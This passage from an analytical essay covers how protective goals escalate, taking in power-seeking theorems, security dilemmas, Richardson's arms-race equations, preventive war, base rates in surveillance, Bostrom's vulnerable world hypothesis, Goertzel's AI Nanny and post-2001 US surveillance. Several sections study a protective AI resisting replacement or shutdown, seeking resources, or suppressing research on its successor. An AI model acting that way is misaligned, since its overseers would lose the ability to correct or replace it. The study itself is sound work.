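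Suppose an agent protects one house and is indifferent to the house next door. If it can take more resources from next door than it uses in taking them, and the gain lets it protect its own house better than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy takes them. Some concern for the neighbours may not prevent this. Suppose the agent can score 90 points for its own house without the neighbours' resources and 95 with them. It still takes them if the state of the neighbours' house can never change its score by as much as 5 points. If that state can change the score by 5 points or more, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will take the resources.

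Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe made of bits, in which an agent can burn a bit to gain energy or spend energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it changes zeros to ones or burns them, leaving at most one 0. The agent therefore interferes even with regions it cares about, and an assistant that maximises an elderly woman's safety might likewise interfere with her.

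Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model represents self-preservation only crudely. Because the agent exists outside the universe it acts on, its death has to be represented as a state that takes away its useful actions. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best available strategy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start behaving this way.

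### A better protector

If the only goal is the woman's safety, it shouldn't matter who or what provides it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over.

Omohundro expected that even a system with many copies of itself would usually try to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. This suggests why the weaker protector might hesitate to hand over to its successor. How much this matters depends on how well the old protector knows the new one. Suppose the woman has a 95 per cent chance of staying safe with the present assistant. With a successor, her chance would be 99 per cent if it shares the goal and 80 per cent if it doesn't. The present assistant should step aside only if it is at least about 79 per cent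 sure that the successor shares the goal.

This objection works well for mandates that allow a routine handover, such as a change of guards or a tested new version of the same network defender. It fails when the principal wants less protection. If the daughter decides her mother needs more freedom and orders a replacement assistant that leaves the front door unlocked, the old assistant will rate the replacement as a worse protector. The same problem arises if she cancels the protection altogether.

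### Random goals and chosen goals

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who writes of "instrumental divergence", doubts that agents with very different goals converge as strongly as Bostrom's thesis suggests. According to Clark, Gallow finds that randomly selected desires only bias an agent toward certain choices. These biases favour keeping one's desires and keeping more choices open, but Gallow would not give "better than even odds" to choices that promote the agent's survival.

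Clark answers that a goal can itself create the incentive to avoid shutdown. If the goal requires continued operation, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever happens with other goals. This is a good answer for a standing guard, but not for tasks like "encrypt this database" or "fit a handrail", where the protector isn't needed once the work is finished. Clark also concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size.

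Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems likewise matters most for predictions about an AI whose goal nobody knows. The argument that a guard with an open-ended mandate would come to protect itself is based mainly on what guarding requires, not on those theorems.

### From incentive to behaviour

An agent can have an incentive to protect itself and never act on it. A smoke alarm has a purely protective job, but it does nothing to stop someone from removing its battery. Clark observes that two agents with the same goal can pose very different levels of danger if only one can model its environment, including the people who control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that continued operation may become useful to an AI system, but denies that every capable system must therefore resist intervention. Researchers have begun to run shutdown experiments to test whether today's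 most advanced systems represent shutdown as a setback to their goals.

This objection applies to every protective mandate, but it is strongest for simple devices and agents that do one narrow task, and weaker for the agent on the company's network. Intruders often try to disable security software first, so a competent defender has to prepare for attempts to switch it off. It then needs a way to tell an intruder's attempt from an administrator's.

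## How one party's protection threatens others

People respond to the precautions others take against them, whereas a hazard like a steep staircase does not. When several parties each guard against the rest, one party's protection can threaten another.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that people in general have "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He thought this desire does not always come from greed, because a person content with moderate power may be unable to secure it without acquiring more. Hobbes defined power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good, so people who worry about the future have a reason to gather power now. Even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it.

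In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described how one group's pursuit of safety threatens others, and called this the "security dilemma". Groups with no authority above them fear being attacked or dominated, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep acquiring power, even if safety is all they want.

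### Forts, fleets and railways

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the best-known analysis of the idea, defines the dilemma as a situation in which many of the means a state uses to increase its security decrease the security of others. Householders can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. But the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that naval superiority would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considered this half correct. Germany did intend to use its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to the British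 fleet.

Britain's empire also shows the mechanism Wolfers described, in which a nation has to protect whatever it acquired for protection. Once Britain held India, it had to treat Russia as a neighbour and guard the sea route through South Africa and later Egypt. The statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he heard of a new area Britain had to hold to keep the routes into India safe, and that "those gateways are getting further and further away from India."

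Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends mainly on two things, one of which is whether attacking is easier than defending. He didn't use numbers, but a simple example shows how this works. Suppose defence has the advantage, so that each unit of a country's arms can hold off two units of its rival's. If country A adds ten units, its margin of safety rises by 20 and country B's falls by 10. B can restore its margin with five units, which leaves A 15 better off than before. Any further replies get smaller.

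Now suppose offence has the advantage, so each unit of arms offsets only half a unit of the rival's. If A buys ten units, its margin rises by 5. B needs 20 units to offset A's ten, and once B buys them, A's margin is 15 lower than before A bought anything.

When attack has the advantage over defence, states also gain by striking first. Before 1914 European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories, won with fairly small losses, and most expected the next war to be similar. They believed that the first army to move could disrupt the other side's mobilisation. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. Jervis thought that leaders who had known this would have sent their armies to their own trenches instead. So the dilemma depends on what leaders believe about weapons as well as on what the weapons can do. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence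 to dominate, so they could adopt a less threatening posture. But a strong defence reassures only states that want nothing more than safety. Germany wanted to change the status quo and looked for ways to break through.

It also matters whether countries can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A fort can't be used to invade another country. Russia chose a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder to supply any invading army, including Russia's own when it invaded them. If country A invests only in defences like these, country B loses no security and has no reason to respond.

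The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel supports him, since it relied on anti-aircraft weapons, which seem purely defensive. But Jervis sided with the British foreign secretary Sir John Simon, who held that some weapons clearly belong in one category or the other, even if nobody can draw an exact line between them. In 1922, the United States and Japan agreed by treaty to limits that made it harder for each to attack the other. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's navy was then too small to defeat the American fleet far from home, and the United States had no protected bases from which to attack Japan.

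Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety buy the same arms as aggressors and gain by striking first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma operates, but states can often find levels of arms that keep all of them fairly safe. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
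| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | There is no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can show their intentions by what they buy, and they get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable: Europe would have been here in the early 1900s if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

Leaders can also misread each other. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a frightened rival's objection proves that it is aggressive. Jervis observed that leaders who think this way see money as the only cost of arms and so lose an important reason for restraint. But leaders who are very alert to the security dilemma can make the opposite mistake, as the British did in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a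 man with limited grievances.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, tried to describe this feedback mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews his two equations for the arms x and y of countries A and B:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' arms change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure "fatigue", the extent to which a country's existing arms discourage it from adding more. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which push a country to arm regardless of how many arms its rival has.

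Suppose two countries each start with 10 units of arms and adjust their arms once a year. In the first case, both have a reaction coefficient of 0.2, a fatigue coefficient of 0.4 and a grievance of 4. Each adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 + 4 = 2 units in the first year. The second case swaps the reaction and fatigue coefficients, so each country adds 6 units. The third case keeps the swapped coefficients but replaces the grievance with goodwill of −1.

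| Year | Weak reaction, grievance | Strong reaction, grievance | Strong reaction, goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 54.6 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 165.8 | 36.0 |
| 20 | 19.9 | 1,130.1 | 196.7 |

In the first case, arms settle at 20 units, where reaction and grievance balance fatigue. In the second, the yearly increase grows by a fifth every year. In general, arms settle when ab is greater than kl and grow without limit when it is smaller.

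These cases match the earlier example about offence and defence. A country that reacts weakly wants half a unit more for each unit its rival adds, which is what B needed when defence had the advantage. A country that reacts strongly wants two units more, which is what B needed when offence had the advantage.

In the goodwill case, the balance point is 5 units, and countries that start above or below it move further away. They race if they start with 10 units each, and disarm completely within nine years if they start with 4. Two countries with no quarrel can therefore end up in an arms race because both were well armed when they began to watch each other.

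Richardson called the equations "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support for them. Smith points out that pressure from a domestic arms industry could produce the same growth even if neither country was reacting to the other. Surveys of later research have found only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in military spending. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers. In Fearon's formal model of arming, a race between unequal rivals can lead to either war or peace. Richardson's equations show that fear alone can drive an arms race, but the evidence doesn't establish how often this happens.

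### How much power is enough

Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, two American theorists of international relations, both assumed that states seek survival in a world with no authority above them. They disagreed about whether states ever reach a point where they stop seeking more security.

Mearsheimer argued that great powers generally don't stop seeking power until they dominate the system. Gowan sets out his reasoning in *A Calculus of Power*. A state can't know what margin over its neighbours would make it safe today, and it can't predict how strong they will be in ten or twenty years. The best way to be safe is therefore to become the hegemon, a state so dominant that no other great power can challenge it. In Mearsheimer's view, only "a misguided state" would pass up a chance at hegemony because it thought it already had enough power.

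As The National Interest's *The Best Defense* explains, he did not claim that every state seeks hegemony all the time. Most lack the capacity, and they could lose the power they have if they tried and failed. States that can try for hegemony seek it in their own region, because it is hard to send armies across oceans.

Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, held that too little power may invite an attack on a state, while too much may lead other states to arm and join forces against it. Since states ultimately want security and value power only as a possible means to it, sensible leaders try to have an appropriate amount. Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* says that Waltz's states aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, and that Waltz seemed to think offensive wars were a bad idea.

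The defeats of Napoleon and Hitler are the obvious evidence for Waltz's view. Jervis observed that a single dominant nation has waged most major campaigns of expansion, and that coalitions of roughly equal states usually defend the existing order. Even successful expansion can create lasting distrust. After 1871 Bismarck wanted to preserve the status quo, but his earlier wars had made other powers wary of him and harder to win over as partners.

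Mearsheimer agreed that threatened states balance against aggressors, but thought Waltz's side exaggerated how much this restrains them. He found little historical evidence that offence rarely succeeds. Bismarck's successful wars support his view, even if they left distrust behind. Balancing can also be slow and unreliable. For example, three coalitions against Napoleon broke up before he was defeated.

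In the years after the Soviet Union collapsed, other states did not form a coalition against the much stronger United States. This was awkward for Waltz, but he maintained in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that realist theory still had explanatory power.

Earlier American history is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's advice. For most of its existence, the United States was secure at relatively little cost and threatened few others. Conquering the Philippines then gave it a new security problem, because it could not protect the islands without compromising Japan's defences, and Japan could not protect its own territory without endangering the islands.

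Mearsheimer is right that states can't know how much power is enough, but they also can't know how much will provoke a coalition against them. His argument supports expansion only if trying to dominate is safer than staying put, and that depends largely on Jervis's variables. In 1914, German leaders who believed in the offensive saw no way to simply keep their position. Nuclear missiles on submarines create nearly the opposite situation. Neither side can target the other's submarines with its missiles, so each can retaliate after an attack whatever its rival builds. Jervis put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than one per cent of national income, most of it spent on redundant systems. This is about as close as states come to having enough security, although governments may still match a rival's missiles if they think falling behind looks weak.

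Slenzok's *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* criticises the theory on economic grounds. Baldwin's objection about the cost of security also applies to the theory, but even if arms were free, the danger of provoking others would give a state reason to stop acquiring them.

The claim that more control always adds security can therefore be true of each step considered alone but false once others respond. In the example where offence has the advantage, ten more units make A safer as long as B does not respond. Generals in A and B who judge each purchase on the assumption that the other side won't respond will approve every one. If A's general foresees that B will answer with 20 units, security itself is a reason to stop. But a general who takes B's 20 units as proof of hostility will ask for 40 more.

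## Acting against threats before they appear

A general who strikes a neighbouring country's army as it masses at the border is acting pre-emptively, because an attack is imminent. Bombing that country's arms factories years before any war is preventive, because the general only predicts an attack.

Protectors who act earlier act on weaker evidence and against more people, and they move from stopping attacks to trying to stop possible attackers. A guard who catches a burglar climbing through a window can see the burglary. To stop burglaries a week ahead, the guard has to watch people who have not done anything yet, and to stop them a year ahead, the guard has to consider anyone who has the tools to break in.

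### The burning of the *Caroline*

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada held Navy Island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried supplies to them. A British force crossed to the American side at night, set the ship on fire and killed at least one American. Britain called this self-defence. In a note of 24 April 1841, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to the encyclopedia article *Caroline affair*, his correspondence with the British envoy Lord Ashburton helped establish anticipatory self-defence as a principle of international law, with a high threshold for using it.

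The raid may not have met that threshold. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, quotes the English lawyer Robert Phillimore, who defended the raid in 1842 on the grounds that the rebels were firing on the British frontier day and night. His defense describes an attack already under way, but a late twentieth-century historian concluded that the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements, which also included proportionality.

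Webster's imminence test limits when a protector may strike first. An imminent attack usually leaves signs that others can check, such as troops at a border. It also either happens or fails to happen within a short time, and the permission to strike first then ends. A threat that might develop over the next ten years provides neither checkable signs nor an early end to that permission.

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter of 1945 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and only until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Lawyers disagree about whether this leaves room for the *Caroline* rule, under which a state may use force first to stop an attack that is about to begin. Even the *Caroline* rule doesn't cover an attack that a state expects some years from now.

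### Threats that are still forming

President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 broadened the meaning of "preemption" to include preventive war, as Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* explains. In a preventive war, a state uses force without evidence of an imminent attack to stop a serious threat from growing. NORTHCOM, the US military command for North America, quoted Bush's promise to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". Governments had used preventive force before, but Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* describes making it a formal doctrine as a departure.

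Bush argued that a greater threat makes inaction riskier, and so strengthens the case for acting "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The argument has some merit, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a terrorist nuclear bomb that would kill 500,000 people amounts to an expected loss of 500 lives, which justifies a good deal of effort. But besides the time and place, a government can be wrong about whether the enemy has the weapon or intends to attack at all.

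The journalist Ron Suskind attributed a more radical rule to Bush's vice president, Dick Cheney. In the PBS interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, he read out his account of a briefing, two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, about Pakistani scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. In this account, Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that they were, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

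Suppose an attack would cost $100 billion and has a 16 per cent chance of happening, and each protective measure costs $3 billion and halves that chance. A protector who compares costs with expected losses takes two measures and stops at 4 per cent, because a third would save only $2 billion. Cheney's rule treats an attack as certain if its chance is at least 1 per cent, so a protector who follows it takes five measures, which lower the chance to 0.5 per cent. That protector would take all five even at $19 billion each, because the total of $95 billion is still less than $100 billion.

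The rule removes the stopping point at 4 per cent. Taken literally, it leaves another just below 1 per cent, but nobody could have measured whether the chance that those scientists were helping al-Qaeda was 0.5 or 2 per cent. Suskind said in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that the rule separated analysis from action and made "mere suspicion" the threshold. Suspicion can remain however many protective measures are taken.

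The rule of treating a 1 per cent threat as a certainty can also contradict itself. Invading a country to keep its weapons from terrorists may carry a 1 per cent chance that its scientists flee and sell the weapons. If the government treats that chance as a certainty too, it must both invade and not invade. No government could apply the rule consistently, and Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observed that the Bush administration hadn't responded to every 1 per cent threat this way. Because the rule covers more threats than a government can act on, officials can choose among them on other grounds.

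### Iraq and Iran

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones. UN inspectors were already working there and had said they needed months more. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of these weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed about 4,500 American service members and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. It shows how much harm a false alarm can do when the response is an invasion. One bad outcome doesn't refute a policy of acting on small probabilities, though, because most of the threats such a policy responds to will turn out to be false.

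Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is a better test of prevention, because it destroyed its target. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* recounts Israel's argument that it had to strike before the reactor went critical, since bombing it afterwards could cause a meltdown. This shifts the meaning of "imminent" from an attack that is about to happen, as in Webster's test, to a chance of prevention that is about to disappear. A protector can make the same argument about almost any growing threat.

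In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to make nuclear weapons. Drawing on the same research, The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* adds that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the attack and that the reactor was poorly suited to a weapons programme.

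Nobody can know whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme later without the strike, but the strike seems to have created the intention it was meant to prevent, which is a problem for defenders of prevention. Arms that frighten a rival can have the same effect. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly concludes that such strikes may halt a nuclear programme temporarily, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

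Israel again argued that its window to act was closing when it attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders in June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year or even a few months. The American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. The United States joined the attack nine days after it began and bombed three nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who in the following months could not verify where its highly enriched uranium was.

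*Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), an opinion article published during the strikes and within days of the first attack, warned that they might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. It argued that Israel's superior forces and undeclared nuclear weapons should have given the country the confidence to be more measured. The 2026 war shows at least that the 2025 strikes did not end the confrontation.

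### Ten plotters in a million

A state that fears attack by other states has only a few possible attackers to watch, but a police force that wants to find terrorists before they act has to search a whole population, and nearly everyone it searches is innocent.

Suppose a city of a million people contains 10 plotters, and the police have a test that flags 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. The test will probably catch all ten plotters, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Someone it flags therefore has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a plotter, even though the test is "99 per cent accurate". For half of the people flagged to be plotters, the test would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

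The police can improve the odds by giving another test to everyone they have flagged. The table shows what happens if each test is as good as the first and the tests' mistakes are independent of each other.

| Tests in a row | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 0.1 |

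The mistakes of different tests are rarely independent. If one test wrongly flags a chemistry teacher for reading about explosives, another that uses the same browsing records probably will too.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the police respond to them. Looking briefly at 10,000 files does modest harm, but arresting 10,000 people would mean jailing about a thousand innocent people for each plotter, and some of their relatives might become hostile to the police.

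### Chicago's list

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List because it considered them especially likely to be involved in gun violence. The list was based on a statistical model that counted how often police had arrested each person with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of a later victim. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

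Over the following year, Chicago had 405 homicide victims, three of whom were on the list. People on the list were 233 times as likely as the average resident to die by homicide, but only 0.7 per cent of them did. According to the evaluation's figures, 338 of the 405 victims had no recorded link to an earlier homicide victim, so a model based on such links could not have identified them.

To test the list's effect, Saunders and colleagues compared the people on it with former arrestees who had similar risk scores, records and backgrounds. The people on the list were no less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting. Homicides in the city were falling, but the decline began before the list existed. Police had more contact with people on the list and were 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting, though that estimate is based on the arrests of only nine people on the list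 and five in the matched group.

The model predicted who would be a victim, but officers apparently used its list to find suspects. The Chicago police told the researchers that officers checked the list for possible culprits after a shooting. The researchers thought this explained the extra arrests better than a rise in shootings did, but they couldn't rule out a rise because dates were missing.

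The trial leaves open whether prediction can work. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and more than two thirds of the presentations researchers observed at police management meetings did not mention the list. The department replied that the program had since "evolved greatly" and did not use race or socioeconomic data (Fortune, 2016). The developers claimed that 29 per cent of a later version's top 400 subjects were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This is a large improvement, but about 284 of the 400 were not involved. If the police had offered those people counselling or job training, listing them by mistake would have done little harm.

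### If anyone could destroy a city

The case for prevention is strongest for attacks so destructive that society couldn't survive even a few of them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can un-invent a technology.

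Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered how to build a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Banning the research would fail because others would rediscover the method, and the ingredients would be everywhere. Punishment would deter most people, but not what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

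Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He suggests that persuading half of them to change might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would require. It might be one or many thousands, depending on whether a new weapon would let one person kill everyone or a million people.

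The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve its gravest cooperation problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade.

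If nuclear weapons were easy to make, states would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and sends suspicious ones to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or dispatch the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

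This design partly avoids the base-rate problem, because most alarms lead only to a question. But if the software wrongly flagged each of 8 billion people once every ten years, officers would have to handle about 2.2 million false alarms a day. The system would also have to be almost perfect. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the system stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight cities would still be destroyed, and the protector would have a strong reason to ask for more control.

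Bostrom also considers what frightened states might do without such a system. They might imprison anyone judged, from unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Jailing everyone flagged by the single test in the example above would mean imprisoning ten times as many innocent people per plotter.

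The Panopticon would take years to build, and warning of a black ball might come only hours or days ahead, so waiting for one to appear before starting construction may not work. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He acknowledges that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation.

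Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says that the strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that it is. Cheney's rule omits this weighing by probability. Bostrom also limits the argument to preventing acts that almost everyone strongly opposes, and does not judge whether more surveillance would be good overall. Surveillance of citizens would do little about states that gain by striking first, and it might make them more dangerous, so he thinks general protection would also require strong global governance.

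In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance. That warning matters even if the hypothesis is true. A global surveillance system that fell into the wrong hands could keep a tyranny in power indefinitely, and intrusive policing might radicalise people who would otherwise have been harmless. If the system removed a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of devastation but added a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of permanent tyranny, it would be worth having only if devastation were more than twice as bad as permanent tyranny.

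Some measures in Bostrom's paper avoid most of these objections. He suggests vetting staff in certain biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored firms supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. But they cover only dangers that experts can already identify.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed giving the job of prevention to an AI somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. This "nanny" would keep dangerous technologies in check while people worked out how to create far more intelligent machines safely. Goertzel believed that technology can't be stopped, that it lets small groups do ever more damage, and that humans are increasingly unable to monitor it. He also thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a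 vastly superhuman AI that reliably did good.

Goertzel himself disliked the idea and compared it to government, as something offensive but necessary. Under his proposal, the nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals and from doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals.

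The time limit is unusual in a protective mandate, and it is in tension with another of the nanny's goals, to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out the rest. A more intelligent AI is such a technology, so the nanny could have a reason to suppress research on its own successor until the deadline approached. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later journal article on the proposal, also mentions a version that would hold back vastly superhuman AI permanently.

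Goertzel answered the objection that Omohundro's drives would lead the nanny to seek power. He replied that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, whereas the nanny would have no rivals. This answer is weak because Omohundro's chess robot has no competitor either, yet it has a reason to resist being unplugged. The nanny would have the same reason to resist if people decided after fifty years that they had made a mistake.

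Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the claim that the nanny would be easier to build. According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, they suggested that programming a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a "Friendly" AI, the kind of superhuman system that Goertzel considered far out of reach. Goertzel admitted that if the designers specified the goals badly, the nanny might also misread its instruction to stay open to correction. He answered that people should get a feel for how it behaved before giving it too much power, and compare its risks with those of the alternatives.

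## The growth of United States surveillance after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, the United States gave its intelligence agencies new powers to find terrorists before they could act. Over the next 25 years, several of those powers spread to other threats and uses. This is usually called mission creep, the gradual extension of an institution's powers or purposes beyond the original ones. But the government also gave up one of its largest programmes after it had achieved very little.

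### The Patriot Act and STELLARWIND

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a court that meets in secret to approve spying inside the United States. To tap someone's phone there for intelligence purposes, the government generally had to show the court probable cause that the person was working for a foreign power.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask the FISA court to order any business to hand over "any tangible things", including records and documents, for an investigation into terrorism or spying. The earlier rule covered only a few kinds of company, such as hotels and car-rental firms, and required the FBI to have specific facts linking the customer to a foreign power.

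That same month, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to go much further without the court's approval. Under the cover name STELLARWIND, the NSA collected the contents of some international calls and emails, as well as bulk records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages. Bush renewed the authorisation every month or two, and his lawyers argued that a president's wartime powers overrode the limits in FISA. Few members of Congress or judges knew about the programme until *The New York Times* revealed part of it in December 2005.

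Between 2004 and 2007 the administration kept STELLARWIND going but moved its parts, one by one, under orders from the FISA court. It looked for a statute that could cover each part, and chose section 215 for the telephone records.

### A record of nearly every call

From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered certain telephone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records, and it renewed the order about every 90 days. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

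By then section 215 required the records to be relevant to an authorised investigation. The government argued that everyone's calls were relevant because terrorists' calls were among them and analysts needed the whole collection to find the connections. The public could not contest this interpretation because it was secret. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew of it as a member of the Intelligence Committee, could only warn in 2011 that Americans would be stunned when they learned how their government had interpreted the Patriot Act. They learned in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders. The court first explained its reasoning in an opinion that August, seven years after the first order.

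The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, conducted the most thorough public examination. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) describes how an analyst could search only for a number that the NSA had reason to suspect was linked to terrorism, but could then follow contacts for three steps. If each number has 75 new contacts, a single search reaches 5,625 numbers in two steps and more than 420,000 in three.

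Three of the board's five members concluded that section 215 didn't authorise the programme, partly because the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them. The government replied that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing section 215. The board answered that this argument "would undermine the public's ability to know what the law is" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

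The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack, and the FBI might well have found him without it. Officials often argued that a database of calls would have revealed that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 2001 hijackers, was in the country, because he had called a known safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board thought the main failure was that agencies hadn't shared what they already knew about him.

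Two dissenting members considered the programme lawful and thought their colleagues had measured its value too narrowly, since call records can also help investigators quickly establish that a foreign plot has no American branch. Such reassurance has some value, but almost any database could provide some of it, so it sets no limit on how much data to collect.

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection under section 215. Phone companies now kept the call records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of a suspect number. It still received more than 434 million records in 2018 for 11 targets. That year it deleted everything it had received since 2015 because the companies had sent records it had no right to hold. It stopped using the programme in 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the programme had cost about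 $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which contained information the FBI didn't already have. Congress let section 215 expire in March 2020.

### Section 702

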